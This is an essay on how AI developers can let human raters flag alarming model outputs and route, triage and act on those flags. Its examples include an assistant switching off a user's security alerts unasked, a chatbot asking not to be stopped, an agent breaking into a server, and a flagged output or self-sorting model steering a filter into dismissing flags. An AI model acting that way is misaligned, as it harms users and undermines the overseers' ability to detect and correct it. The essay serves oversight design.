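Payment records could reveal who sent a flag. If an invoice lists "concern flag, three minutes" beside a rater's code, the vendor's manager can work out who sent it. The developer should add the time to the rater's weekly total without listing it separately. If only three people saw a response, even an anonymous quotation from it could reveal who complained, so the developer should not pass individual flags back to the vendor.

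Limited immunity matters less to raters, since most flags concern the model's behavior and not the rater's mistakes. But some flags expose a mistake. For example, a rater might give the slow-computer response full marks one day and notice the sentence about security alerts the next. Flagging it would reveal the careless score, so the developer should promise not to count such mistakes against the rater. As with ASRS, the promise should not cover deliberate misconduct, such as having a chatbot do the scoring.

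Raters are also easier to punish quietly than pilots, because a vendor can stop offering someone tasks, while the FAA needs a legal process to suspend a license. The developer can look for retaliation by comparing the hours offered to raters who flagged with the hours offered to similar raters who did not. A gap would not prove retaliation, but it would give the developer reason to question the vendor.

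### Contracts and whistleblower laws

Whistleblower laws protect some raters in some places, but few would clearly cover an ordinary concern flag. The European Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive includes self-employed people and those who work for contractors, and the EU's AI Act extends it to people who report breaches of that act. But the directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and a model that adds two odd sentences below a condolence letter may not have broken any law.

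American law protects contractors less. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A freelancer who rates chatbot replies for a vendor would probably not qualify. In 2025, senators introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would also cover independent contractors. The complaint over Levario's firing relies on a federal labor law that protects employees who discuss pay but excludes independent contractors.

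Confidentiality agreements need attention too, since raters may think they forbid flags. The contractors who spoke to 404 Media did so anonymously because they had no permission to talk to the press, and a developer may have good reasons to keep unreleased models out of the news. But the agreement should state plainly that it permits flags:

> You may use the concern flag to report any AI output that worries you, even if your report contains confidential project information. You may also report a suspected violation of the law to a public authority. An honest flag will not reduce your pay, your quality score or your access to tasks, even if it turns out to be wrong. The vendor must not try to find out who sent a flag.

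The contract between the developer and the vendor should include the same promises, with a financial penalty for breaking them. It should also let raters enforce the promises themselves, because otherwise a rater who loses work may have no agreement with the developer to rely on.

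## Routing flags from the vendor to the safety team

Even a rater who trusts these promises can send a flag that nobody with access to the model ever reads. In flag F-20831, for example, a rater reported that a chatbot claimed to have switched off a user's security alerts. If the annotation platform treats this flag like any other comment, the vendor receives it first, and several people may handle it before the safety team hears of it.

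### Handovers along the vendor's chain

A team lead at the vendor who opens a flag can read the response and the rater's note but can't run the model to check whether the behavior happens again. A lead who spends the day answering questions about instructions may treat the flag as another such question, reply "score it under accuracy" and mark it resolved.

If the lead does forward the flag, the wording may change. A rater's note that reads "Says it switched off the security alerts. The user only asked why the laptop was slow" could become "possible error in a tech support task", which omits that the model reportedly did something the user hadn't asked for. If the reference number is also missing, the safety team can't find the output or the checkpoint that produced it.

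The flag next reaches the vendor's project manager, who has several reasons to close it. The manager has to deliver finished tasks on time, and this task already has a valid score. The rubric doesn't mention the behavior, and the client hasn't asked about it and may not welcome a list of its own model's odd remarks. The client may also be causing the time pressure. bianet describes a rater, Victoria, whose client, a leading AI lab, sharply cut the time allowed for each task soon after she started. Raters lost pay for tasks that ran over. No public account appears to show a manager closing a concern flag for these reasons, so this risk is an inference from the incentives.

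At the developer, the flag may reach the person who manages the vendor or the team that ordered the data. Either can look up the checkpoint, but both want the data on time and may assume that further training will remove a strange remark. The safety team may not be watching the rating platforms. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic acknowledged that its February 2026 risk report had not considered its human feedback platforms as a source of risk. In April, an outside tip alerted the company to another problem, involving a few contractors at data-labeling vendors. The tip shows that a developer may need an outsider to tell it what is happening on its own rating projects, though it doesn't prove that the vendors knew and kept quiet.

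Small delays and losses add up along such a chain. Suppose the team lead, the project manager and the developer's data manager each forward a flag one working day after receiving it. A flag filed on Friday then reaches the safety team on Wednesday. If each of them forwards 80% of the flags that deserve it, the share that arrives is

$$0.8^3 \approx 0.51$$

Three fairly conscientious people would lose about half of the flags that matter.

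### Three possible routes

A developer can have flags sent through the vendor, directly to its own staff, or to both at once.

| Route | Speed | Client secrecy | Privacy of user data | Rater's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vendor | Often days | The rater need not learn who the client is | Vendor managers may read and copy the conversation | Vendor managers can see who complained |
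| Directly to the developer | Minutes | Safe if the form mentions only "the client's safety team" | Only the developer's staff receive a copy | Low, if the vendor can't read the flag |
| To both at once | Minutes to the developer, often days through the vendor | Same as the direct route | Both companies hold copies | As high as through the vendor |

Routing flags through the vendor can help because a project manager may know, for example, that the client has told the model to play a manipulative salesman, and can quickly ask a rater what an unclear note means. The safety team can also get this information without the manager by reading the project instructions, which the developer can provide, and questioning raters through the platform.

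Sending every flag to both companies is a weak backup. Suppose the direct route fails 5% of the time because of software faults or an unread inbox, and the vendor route fails 49% of the time, as in the example above. If the failures are independent, adding the vendor route raises the share of flags that arrive from 95% to about 97.5%, but it also lets the vendor's managers see every flag. An automatic alert to a deputy when nobody opens a flag would be a better backup.

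The direct route can still run through the vendor's platform if the form encrypts the flag in the rater's browser so that only the developer can read it. The developer should supply or inspect the form's code, because a vendor that controls the form could read the text before encryption. The vendor could also notice that a rater had sent a flag. To prevent this, the platform can attach an encrypted message of the same size to every submitted task, and nearly all of these messages would be empty. This delays a flag until the rater submits the task, usually by a few minutes. For long agent transcripts, the platform could send a message at regular intervals instead.

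User privacy is another reason to keep the number of recipients small. On OpenAI's Project Lily, contractors rate replies to real ChatGPT conversations. They don't see usernames, but Joseph Cox reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (2026) that they sometimes see a summary of the user's past activity with the chatbot and where the user may live. A program removes personal information first, but OpenAI acknowledges that the program can miss some. A flag that copies the whole conversation would also copy this information, so the developer should mask it until a reviewer needs it to reproduce the response.

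A developer still has to tell users who reads their chats, even if it removes names first. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice on the duty to inform people about the use of their data. The duty applies before any transfer, whether or not the recipient could identify those people. So a developer should tell users before sending their conversations to raters, and the notice should also cover the people who investigate flags.

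For most projects, the direct route is the best choice. Reports of broken tasks and of distress can still go to the vendor.

### Project Lily, xAI and OpenAI's policies

An instruction guide that Joseph Cox saw tells Project Lily contractors to escalate tasks "with potential safety concerns" or personal information. A safety concern could be a user in danger, a dangerous request or a model behaving strangely. A contractor who saw two sentences about grading below a condolence letter might not consider the task a safety concern. The work also involves a chain of several companies. According to The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, Mercor organizes it through a recruiting firm called Crossing Hurdles.

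Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire* (2025) summarizes what workers at xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, told Business Insider (2025) about a different system. The company told them to flag child sexual abuse material and other illegal content in an internal system so that it could quarantine the material and keep it out of future training data. Later, they also had to report such cases to managers. Some said Grok itself had generated abuse material. Quarantine stops a model from learning from such an output, but someone still has to find out why the model produced it.

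Neither Joseph Cox's account nor the summaries of Business Insider's investigation make clear who read these reports, how quickly, or whether anyone examined the model as a result. Getting a report to a manager may not be enough. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin) reports that xAI ignored internal warnings as it embraced sexualized material.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) also provides a direct route. It covers the company's extended workforce and anyone else who provides services to it, and it lists unsafe model behavior among the concerns they may raise. They can write to the compliance team or use an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. Compliance reviews the concern with experts and may take it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board.

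This route would work poorly for everyday flags. A rater has to know that the client is OpenAI, which someone in Katya's position would not. The hotline has no automatic link to the output or checkpoint, so the rater would have to describe the response from memory or copy confidential text. The policy encourages people to discuss safety concerns through normal channels, and offers the hotline to those who are uncomfortable doing so or think an issue needs more attention. It sets a limit of two business days for acknowledging reports of misconduct, but no limit for safety concerns. According to a footnote, outside workers should take most concerns about conduct to their own employer first, and a rater could easily think this applies to model behavior too. The hotline would be more useful as an appeal for a rater who believes the safety team has ignored a serious flag.

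According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Google's reporting channels and its promise of no retaliation also apply to its extended workforce. But Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes its channels (an emergency alert system, a general forum and an anonymous channel) as being for employees.

### A routing table with deputies

A flag needs a named recipient and a deadline, or it may sit in a shared inbox that everyone expects someone else to read. The table below is a proposal for a developer with its own safety team. Each time limit is for a person to open the flag, not to finish investigating it. If the recipient misses the limit, the system alerts the deputy.

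| Level | Example | Recipient | Time limit | Deputy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emergency | An agent with live internet access is breaking into a company's server | Safety engineer on call, by phone | 15 minutes, day or night | Second engineer on call, then the head of safety |
| 2. Urgent | An assistant that can change settings says it has switched off the user's security alerts | Safety reviewer on duty | 4 hours, including weekends | Another reviewer on the same shift |
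| 3. Standard | A chatbot that can only write text asks the user not to close the window because it does not want to stop | Safety reviewer assigned to that model | 1 working day | Safety reviewer on duty |
| 4. Low | A chatbot answers a question about train times correctly but suddenly switches to rhyme | Analyst who looks for patterns across flags | 5 working days | Safety reviewer assigned to that model |

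The system can set the starting level from facts that the rater doesn't have. If the assistant in flag F-20831 had no access to the user's computer, it made up the claim about the alerts, and level 3 is enough. If it could run commands, the alerts may really be off. The system can also check whether training is still under way. The obscene continuations of 2019 would have belonged at level 1, even though they endangered nobody, because the run was getting worse by the hour. Anyone who reads a flag should be able to raise its level, but only the safety team should be able to lower it.

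Deputies need the same access to outputs and checkpoints as the people they replace. Neither the recipient nor the deputy should be responsible for delivering the model on schedule, since that would recreate the project manager's conflict of interest inside the developer. Whether they may halt a training run is a separate decision.

Round-the-clock cover is expensive, and a small developer may have only two or three safety staff. It could send level 1 flags to the engineers already on call for outages and give them a phone number for someone on the safety team. It could also limit rating work on fast training runs to hours when that person is awake.

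### Illegal content

Illegal content needs a separate path because the developer may have duties to the authorities as well as to its users. The U.S. Code section *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires providers of online services to report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children "as soon as reasonably possible" after gaining actual knowledge of it. A flag that waits at the vendor over a weekend delays the report and could lead to a dispute about when the developer knew.

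Quarantining material inside the company does not fulfill this duty. Tangermann writes in *xAI Workers Leak Disturbing Information About Grok Users* that xAI filed no reports with NCMEC for 2024, while OpenAI and Anthropic did report AI-generated abuse material. This doesn't show that xAI failed to pass on its workers' flags, since it isn't clear when the workers filed them or whether the law required a report in each case.

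Deleting the material too early can also break the law. PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2258A* explains that a report to NCMEC counts as a request to preserve the content for one year, and that the provider must keep it secure. A rule that vendors delete project data when a contract ends could destroy evidence unless it exempts reported content.

The illegal-content option should alert a trained reviewer at the developer and a lawyer, each with a deputy. They decide what to report and to whom, since the rules differ between countries. If the model produced the material, they should send the safety team a written notice with the checkpoint code and a brief description, but not the material itself. The safety team can then start looking for the cause.

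### Terms for the vendor contract

Some of the necessary terms already exist. OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* forbids vendors from discouraging anyone from reporting concerns directly to OpenAI, and requires them to provide reporting channels that also cover subcontracted and platform workers. Vendors may not require "concealment of concerns" to meet performance targets. They must also notify OpenAI of security incidents within 48 hours, but a training run that finishes overnight would need a much shorter deadline. None of these terms specifically requires a vendor to pass on a rater's flag about strange model behavior.

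Besides the promises about pay and retaliation, a developer should include these terms:

- The vendor shows the flag button beside every response. Paid work starts only after a test flag has reached the developer's safety team.
- Flags go directly to the developer. The vendor does not read, edit, sort or close them.
- If a rater raises a concern in a chat, an email or a call, the vendor forwards the rater's own words within an hour, without deciding first whether the concern is justified.
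- The vendor names a contact and a deputy who can withdraw a batch of tasks at any hour. The developer does not have to tell them why.
- Time spent on flags and tasks that the developer withdraws do not count against the vendor's delivery targets or reduce its fee.
- Recruiters and subcontractors accept the same terms in writing.
- The vendor records every change to the flag form and every concern it receives by other means. It gives these records to the developer before deleting any project data.

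The developer also needs the right to check how the vendor handles concerns. OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* lets the company request audit logs and inspect relevant records for up to a year after an agreement ends. Those rights exist to protect data, but a similar clause could let the developer find out whether a vendor had removed the button or failed to forward a concern. The term on delivery targets may prevent more trouble than any inspection, because a project manager no longer loses money when a rater stops to report something.

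## Sorting flags when most are false alarms

When flags go directly to the developer, nobody at the vendor filters out the mistaken ones first. The safety team has to do its own triage, sorting flags by urgency and credibility before anyone investigates them. Even careful raters can make this difficult, because alarming outputs are so rare that a small rate of mistakes on ordinary outputs can produce many more false flags than real ones.

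### How many flags are right

Precision is the share of flags that reviewers confirm as showing a real problem. It depends on the base rate *b*, which is the share of outputs that are alarming, and on the detection rate *d*, the share of those outputs that raters flag. It also depends on the false-flag rate *f*, the share of harmless outputs that raters flag. Out of *N* outputs, raters correctly flag *Nbd* and mistakenly flag *N*(1 − *b*)*f*. If reviewers judge every flag correctly, *N* cancels out:

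$$\text{precision} = \frac{bd}{bd + (1-b)f}$$

Suppose raters judge 200,000 outputs in a week, 20 of which are alarming, and flag six of the 20. They also flag 0.5% of the harmless outputs, or one in 200, which adds about 1,000 flags. Then *b* is 0.0001, *d* is 0.3 and *f* is 0.005, so

$$\text{precision} = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.3}{0.0001 \times 0.3 + 0.9999 \times 0.005} \approx 0.006$$

In this invented example, raters mistakenly flag 0.5% of harmless outputs, and only 0.6% of their flags are right. That false-flag rate isn't especially high for people who have been told they don't need to be sure. For one flag in 20 to be right, they could mistakenly flag no more than about one in 1,750 harmless outputs.

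Reading all 1,006 flags at five minutes each would take about 84 hours a week, which is full-time work for two reviewers. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the harmless flags, they would add ten false alarms to the six real problems.

A first filter can remove most of this work. If it keeps 90% of the true flags and 5% of the false ones, about 55 flags remain, which reviewers can read in under five hours. The table compares filtering with two ways of improving the flags themselves.

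| Change | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Raters notice twice as many alarming outputs | 12 | 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Raters make half as many mistaken flags | 6 | 500 | 1.2% |
| The developer adds the first filter | 5.4 | 50 | About 10% |

Doubling the detection rate and halving the false-flag rate have the same effect on precision, but only doubling the detection rate uncovers more problems. A developer that judged its raters by precision alone might push them to flag less, and they would probably stop submitting some doubtful flags that matter. The filter raises precision far more than either change, but it loses 0.6 true flags a week, or about one every 12 days.

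The filter should not delay flags at the emergency level, even though most of them may be harmless. Filtering makes more sense for the standard and low levels, where a flag can wait a day or more.

### A reporting button for phishing emails

Companies already face this problem with phishing emails. In *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) studied a company with more than 56,000 employees in logistics, finance, transport and other businesses. From July 2019 to October 2020, over 21,000 of them had a button in their email program for reporting suspicious messages. The company also sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees at random times.

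About 10% of reports about simulated emails arrived within five minutes of delivery, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if a phishing campaign reached 100 employees, between 8 and 25 would report it, with one report very likely in the first five minutes. That last estimate seems slightly optimistic if only eight employees report. If each report has a 10% chance of arriving within five minutes, the chance of getting at least one in that time is 93% with 25 reports but only 57% with eight.

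The average accuracy of the reports was 68%, or 79% if reporting spam counts as correct. This is far higher than the 0.6% in the invented example, but it appears to count reports of simulated emails as correct, and employees made 11,035 of those. They also reported 7,191 emails that were not part of the exercise. Of these, 3,531 were harmless, 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, and the remaining 1,289 (18%) were more dangerous. A developer that mixes known alarming outputs into ordinary work should exclude them when it calculates precision, or its raters' flags will look more accurate than they are.

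The company could cope with so many mistaken reports because software checked them first. This check could take longer, follow links and use stricter settings than the regular email filter, which had to avoid blocking legitimate messages. Only 689 of the 7,191 reports, or just over 9%, needed a human decision, about one and a half a day. Staff overturned the software's verdict in 50 cases. Lain and colleagues do not report a separate check of the other 6,502 verdicts, so the software may have dismissed some dangerous emails without anyone noticing.

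Even so, the reports were useful. In the last five months, employees sent 918 reports of real phishing. Lain and colleagues searched for similar emails and found 252 large campaigns with 28,830 emails in total. One correct report can justify sorting through many false alarms if it leads to dozens of related messages, and the same may be true of a flag that leads to other outputs from the same checkpoint.

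Employees also kept reporting at a steady rate over the 15 months, with no marked sign of fatigue. But 90% of those who used the button reported six or fewer emails in that time. Raters who see hundreds of outputs a week might flag that many in a month, so they could tire sooner.

The study gives some support to telling people when their reports are correct. The company randomly chose half the participants to hear the result of every report, while the others heard back only when they reported a legitimate email. Employees who received positive feedback went on to report more. But Lain and colleagues did not compare the random halves. Their positive-feedback group of 2,046 included only employees who had reported at least one malicious or simulated email. People assigned to hear every result who had reported only legitimate emails went into the other group of 2,201.

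This could have exaggerated the effect of the feedback. Someone who reports ten emails is more likely to include a malicious one than someone who reports one, so frequent reporters were more likely to end up in the positive-feedback group even if the feedback did nothing. Comparing everyone in the original random halves would avoid this problem.

Lain and colleagues' figures also show why a developer shouldn't give much weight to a person's reporting record. Over 60% of the employees who reported anything were right at least 80% of the time, while 22% were always wrong, but most of those who were always wrong had sent only one report. Records of concern flags would be even less informative, because honest raters would rarely have a flag confirmed.

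### Automatic checks for flagged outputs

Software can follow a suspicious link to see where it leads, but a chatbot's strange remark contains nothing that easy to check. The phishing results therefore don't show that a developer could build a filter as good as the one in the example. Still, software can easily establish some facts about a flagged output.

When the system sets a flag's starting level, it already looks up what the model had access to. It can also compare the rater's quotation with the saved output, look up any role the developer gave the model, check which commands the model ran, and search for earlier flags about the same prompt. These checks may explain many flags before a reviewer opens them.

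The system can also give the same prompt to the same checkpoint many times. If the model behaves strangely in 2% of its answers to that prompt, 100 attempts have an 87% chance of reproducing the behavior. If they do, reviewers have good reason to take the flag seriously. But if the behavior appears in only one answer in 1,000, the chance falls to about 10%, so failing to reproduce it is a poor reason to dismiss the flag. If the model can run commands, the attempts should take place in a closed test environment, since reproducing the behavior could cause real damage.

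### Wikipedia's Article Feedback Tool

Wikipedia tried collecting free-text comments without enough people or software to sort them. Version 5 of its Article Feedback Tool put a comment box at the bottom of articles, and volunteer editors were supposed to read the comments. The ed17 (2013) reported in *Article Feedback tool faces community resistance* that readers submitted an average of 4,100 posts a day while the tool was on about a tenth of English Wikipedia's articles, and that editors had moderated fewer than 10% of the posts. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and built the tool, expected more than 900,000 posts a month if it extended the tool to every article.

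The tool let editors highlight useful comments, mark comments as resolved, hide them, or vote them up or down, but someone had to read each comment first. Oliver Keyes, who dealt with the community for the project, admitted that there were "probably not" enough people to moderate and answer everything. He thought this was acceptable because Wikipedia had always let some bad edits slip through in exchange for the benefits of an open system.

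Editors disagreed about how many comments were useful. In a Wikimedia study, 18 experienced editors judged a sample, with two editors reading each comment. At least one editor found the comment useful in 66% of cases, and both did in 39%. The researchers had invited people who had recently moderated more than ten comments, so these editors may have been more favorable to the tool than most. Guy Macon, an editor who looked at a separate random sample, estimated that about 10% were useful.

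Reviewers could disagree about what counts as a confirmed flag. One might confirm any flag that describes the output correctly, while another might require evidence that the model would misbehave again. Their precision figures would then differ widely for the same flags. The developer should define "confirmed" in writing before counting, and have two reviewers judge some of the flags independently to see how often they agree.

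Wikimedia Foundation's *Article feedback/Version 5/Report* reports that, on average across the English, French and German pilots, editors marked 12% of posts as useful, 46% as needing no action and 17% as inappropriate. English Wikipedia still had about 560,000 unreviewed posts in February 2014. Readers liked the feedback tool, and some went on to edit articles, but editors did not think the useful comments justified the extra work. In early 2013, about 63% of the roughly 175 editors in a discussion opposed wide use of the tool. The foundation abandoned the full rollout that March, after what The Signpost's *Technology report* (2013) called "fairly damning community feedback", and made the tool optional for each article. It removed the tool from the English and French sites in March 2014.

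The phishing button worked and this failed, although their precision was similar. Only 18% of the employees' reports about real emails concerned something dangerous, compared with Wikipedia's 12%. The bigger difference was who had to deal with the rest. At the company, software settled about nine reports in ten, and paid staff whose job was to stop dangerous emails handled the others. On Wikipedia, volunteers had to read the comments one by one, and one of the lessons from the team's own review was that "Nobody likes a pile of homework". A useful comment could also create more work, such as finding out whether the answer to a reader's question existed anywhere.

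Raters would probably send less spam than anonymous readers, because they have instructions and could lose their accounts. But a safety team could easily end up in the editors' position if flags arrived faster than it could read them. Before opening the channel to every rater, a developer should try it on a few projects and measure how many flags arrive and how long each takes to review. If 5,000 outputs produce 25 flags, 200,000 would produce about 1,000 at the same rate.

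### Language models as a first filter

Language models can sort free text that older software handles poorly, and researchers have recently tested this on hospital incident reports. Like concern flags, these reports describe events in people's own words, and most are not serious. *Machine Learning to Prioritize High-Severity Patient Safety Events for Institutional Investigation* (Chen, Islam and colleagues, 2026) used 101,239 reports from a large Canadian health system. A hospital committee had classified 1,037 of them, or 1%, as high-severity events, which include deaths and life-threatening harm.

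Chen and colleagues trained several models to put the most serious reports at the top of a list. The best was a version of Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion parameters that anyone can download. They tested it on a fifth of the reports, which they had kept out of training. The first 200 reports on its list, about 1% of the test set, included 77% of the high-severity events. When they instead ordered the reports by the severity ratings hospital staff gave when filing them, the first 200 included only 21%.

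This is another reason not to rely on raters to judge how dangerous an output is. Their descriptions are still valuable, since the language model worked only from such descriptions.

Training the model to rank reports also worked better than training it to categorize them. The first 200 reports from the category version included 63% of the high-severity events. A ranking is more practical for a safety team with limited time, because reviewers can start at the top and read as far as they can each day. With fixed categories, a busy week might leave them with 300 "urgent" flags and no indication of where to start.

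The model's performance held up when Chen and colleagues trained it on older reports and tested it on the most recent ones. But a developer would struggle to copy the method at first, for lack of data. Chen and colleagues had 1,037 high-severity reports from just over eight years. At six true flags a week, a developer would need more than three years to collect as many. It would probably have to start with a general-purpose language model and written instructions, and train its own filter later.

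*Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* suggests that a general-purpose model can do some sorting well. OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with expert pharmacists on 96% of medication error classifications. The researchers proposed that a clinician could verify its classifications. But deciding whether an incident was a medication error is easier than recognizing a kind of model behavior that nobody has described before.

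High overall accuracy can also hide dangerous mistakes. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three chatbots on patients' questions about breathing problems. Depending on the chatbot, 5% to 13% of answers recommended less urgent care than the case required, compared with 8% to 22% among the 50 high-risk cases. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because a recommendation can't be too low for a case that needs no urgent care. The high-risk figure is still more useful when a life may depend on the answer. A developer should likewise measure how often its filter rejects true flags, since a filter that rejected every flag in the invented example would be right 99.4% of the time.

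### Flags that a filter may discard

A filter trained on earlier decisions can learn to overlook the same things earlier reviewers did. The committee had reviewed only 2,675 of the 101,239 hospital reports, and Chen and colleagues treated the rest as low priority, as the hospital had. But if staff had regularly missed one kind of serious event, the model would have learned to rank such events near the bottom, and this would have counted as a success in the test.

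The problem is worse for concern flags, because their main purpose is to reveal behavior that nobody foresaw. Suppose five of the six true flags in the invented example describe familiar behavior, such as threats, and one describes something new. If the filter keeps 98% of the familiar flags but only 50% of the new ones, it keeps

$$\frac{5 \times 0.98 + 1 \times 0.5}{6} = 0.9$$

of the true flags. The developer would see a filter that keeps 90% and might not realize that it throws away half of what the developer most needs to learn.

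Checking a random sample of the rejected flags can reveal that the filter has broken down completely, but it will rarely catch a single new behavior in time. The filter rejects about 950 flags a week, and on average 0.6 of them are true. If reviewers read 50 rejected flags each week, they'll find a true one only about once every seven months.

Reviewers would do better to spend some of that time on flags that look least like earlier ones. Software can compare the wording of each note and output with past flags and pick out the most unusual. Many of these will be harmless, but they are more likely than a random sample to include a new kind of misbehavior. Flags that raters marked "something else" also deserve a closer look, since the raters may have seen something the categories don't cover.

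The filter should therefore decide only the order in which people read flags, and the developer should keep the ones nobody reads. When reviewers confirm a new behavior, they can search the old flags for it and may find that raters first reported it weeks earlier.

A language model used to filter flags can be influenced by text in the flagged output, such as a sentence claiming that reviewers have already approved the response. If the developer sorts the flags with the model under investigation, that model may also classify its own strange behavior as normal. Using a different model, along with simple rules it can't override, would reduce both risks. For example, a rule could send a flag to a person whenever three raters independently report the same behavior.

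### Grouping flags by checkpoint

Counting flags for each checkpoint can reveal a problem even if no one recognizes it from a single note. Suppose the 200,000 weekly outputs come from 200 checkpoints, with 1,000 outputs each. At a false-flag rate of 0.5%, a normal checkpoint should receive about five flags. If one receives 15, the developer needs to know how often that would happen by chance.

The Poisson distribution gives the answer if harmless flags arise independently and at the same rate for every checkpoint. With *X* as the number of flags and an expected number of five,

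$$P(X \ge 15) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{14} \frac{5^k e^{-5}}{k!} \approx 0.00023$$

A normal checkpoint would receive 15 or more flags in a week about twice in 10,000 weeks, so 15 flags in one week is strong evidence that the checkpoint isn't normal, even if each flag looks trivial on its own.

The developer has to allow for the number of checkpoints it examines. If it investigated every checkpoint with ten or more flags, each normal one would have about a 3% chance of triggering an investigation, so around six of the 200 would do so every week. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of a false alarm by the number of comparisons. To keep the chance of any false alarm in a week below 5%, the developer would limit the chance for each checkpoint to 0.05/200, or 0.00025. A threshold of 15 flags just meets this limit. It would still produce two or three false alarms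 a year, which a safety team could easily handle.

The independence assumption often fails. Suppose the vendor shows every output to two raters, and both always find the same harmless outputs odd. Flags then arrive in pairs. A normal checkpoint gets an average of 2.5 pairs and needs eight to reach 15 flags. The chance of that is about 42 in 10,000, nearly 20 times higher than before, so 200 checkpoints would produce a false alarm almost every week.

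Counting flagged outputs instead of flags solves this problem. The developer should also check how many raters contributed to a high count, because one person who flags everything could push a checkpoint over the threshold. Flags from raters who have discussed a strange remark with each other aren't independent. Flag counts also depend on the task. A checkpoint that writes horror stories will probably get more flags than one that answers questions about train times, so the developer should compare checkpoints on similar tasks and, if possible, assign raters to them at random.

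Grouping works best when a checkpoint misbehaves often. If 5% of a checkpoint's 1,000 outputs are alarming and raters flag 30% of those, it will receive about 20 flags, including those on harmless outputs, and has roughly a 90% chance of reaching 15. But if all of the week's 20 alarming outputs came from a single checkpoint, it would receive about 11 flags and have only a 12% chance of reaching 15.

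Applying the first filter before counting makes this second case much easier to detect. A normal checkpoint would then average 0.25 remaining flags, and four or more would occur by chance only about once in 7,500 checkpoint-weeks. The checkpoint with 20 alarming outputs would have an 85% chance of reaching four. This assumes that the filter recognizes the behavior, so the developer should count flags both before and after filtering. The unfiltered count can catch frequent behavior that the filter doesn't recognize, while the filtered count is better at catching rarer behavior that the filter does recognize. Raising the threshold for the unfiltered count to 16 would keep the combined chance of a false alarm below 5% a week.

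The developer should count flags more often than once a week. After the sign flip of 2019, when every continuation was obscene, raters who flagged 30% of them would have sent about 15 flags in the first 50 outputs they read. Checking more often creates more chances for a false alarm, so hourly checks need stricter limits than weekly ones, but a fault this severe would quickly exceed even a strict limit.

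Some behavior is spread too thinly across checkpoints for any one of them to stand out. If the remark about being tested appears in one output out of 1,000 at every checkpoint, raters will send about 60 flags about it in a week, but each checkpoint will receive fewer than one on average. The developer should also group flags by what the model did, using the raters' notes and highlighted passages, because 60 flags about the same remark would be hard to miss in one list.

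## What a flag can stop or delay

Triage determines which flags the safety team reads first, but not how the team should respond to one that looks serious. Responses range from recording the flag to holding back a finished model, and raters see too little of the model to choose among them. A flag should therefore automatically start checks that take little effort, while more disruptive steps should require better evidence and more authority.

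### Six consequences in order of cost

The scale below is a proposal, and its costs are rough.

| Consequence | Main cost | Evidence needed | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logged note | Almost nothing | Any flag | The system does it automatically |
| Second opinion | A few minutes | A flag that the automatic checks do not explain | Any safety reviewer |
| Targeted test | A few hours | A second reader is also alarmed, or several raters independently report the same behavior | Any safety reviewer |
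| Paused batch | Hours of rating work | Signs that the tasks are harming raters or that their scores are making the model worse | Safety reviewer on duty, through the vendor's contact |
| Halted training run | Idle computers and a later finish | A test reproduces serious behavior, or raters flag many outputs from the same run | Safety engineer on call for up to 12 hours, then the head of safety |
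| Blocked release | Days or weeks of delay | A test confirms a serious fault, or a credible concern remains untested | Head of safety for two days, then a committee independent of the product team |

Flag F-20831 concerns the assistant that said it had switched off the security alerts. The system logs the flag and finds that the assistant could run commands. A reviewer then shows the response to two other raters, without mentioning the flag, and asks whether the model did anything that worries them. If they point to the same sentence, the reviewer gives the assistant 100 similar requests in a closed test environment and checks whether the alerts are still on afterwards. If the assistant switches them off even three times, the developer has good reason to hold the release until it fixes the problem.

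Some flags should skip the early steps. If an agent is breaking into a company's server, the engineer on call should stop it first and investigate later. A step that is easy to undo also needs less evidence. A training run can resume from its last saved checkpoint, so a needless pause mostly wastes computer time. On 1,000 chips that cost $3 an hour each, a two-hour pause would cost $6,000. By contrast, a developer can't take back advice a released model has already given.

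The time limits in the last column let people act on incomplete evidence without giving them a permanent veto. When a limit expires, someone with more authority has to either extend the stop, giving written reasons, or let the work continue.

### How the Andon cord works

After the sign flip of 2019, Ziegler and colleagues wished for an Andon cord that would let any labeler stop training. Toyota's actual cord first calls for help. According to the company's description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a worker who notices something wrong pulls a rope or pushes a button, which lights a numbered lamp on a large board. A supervisor hurries over while the line keeps moving. The line stops at the end of the current job only if they haven't solved the problem by then.

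This leaves the supervisor roughly 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory* (2026), which draws on a handbook by Liker and Meier. A second pull cancels the stop. If the line stops, only one segment stops at first, because small stocks of cars between segments keep the others running for a few minutes.

Toyota's own publicity sometimes omits the delay between a cord pull and a line stop. Toyota UK's *Andon* says that pulling the cord automatically halts production, but when a reader asked about this, the company said the team leader first has some time to address the issue. In Lean Blog's *Andon Cords at the Toyota Takaota Plant* (2012), a visitor reports that workers pulled cords almost constantly but the line rarely stopped.

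Toyota's line stops by default when nobody solves the problem, and this is the most useful part of its system for a developer to copy. In many other workplaces, an unanswered warning changes nothing. A training program could call the engineer on duty and pause at the next checkpoint if nobody responds within 30 minutes. With such a rule, OpenAI's 2019 run would have been paused by morning even if the researchers had slept through the alarm.

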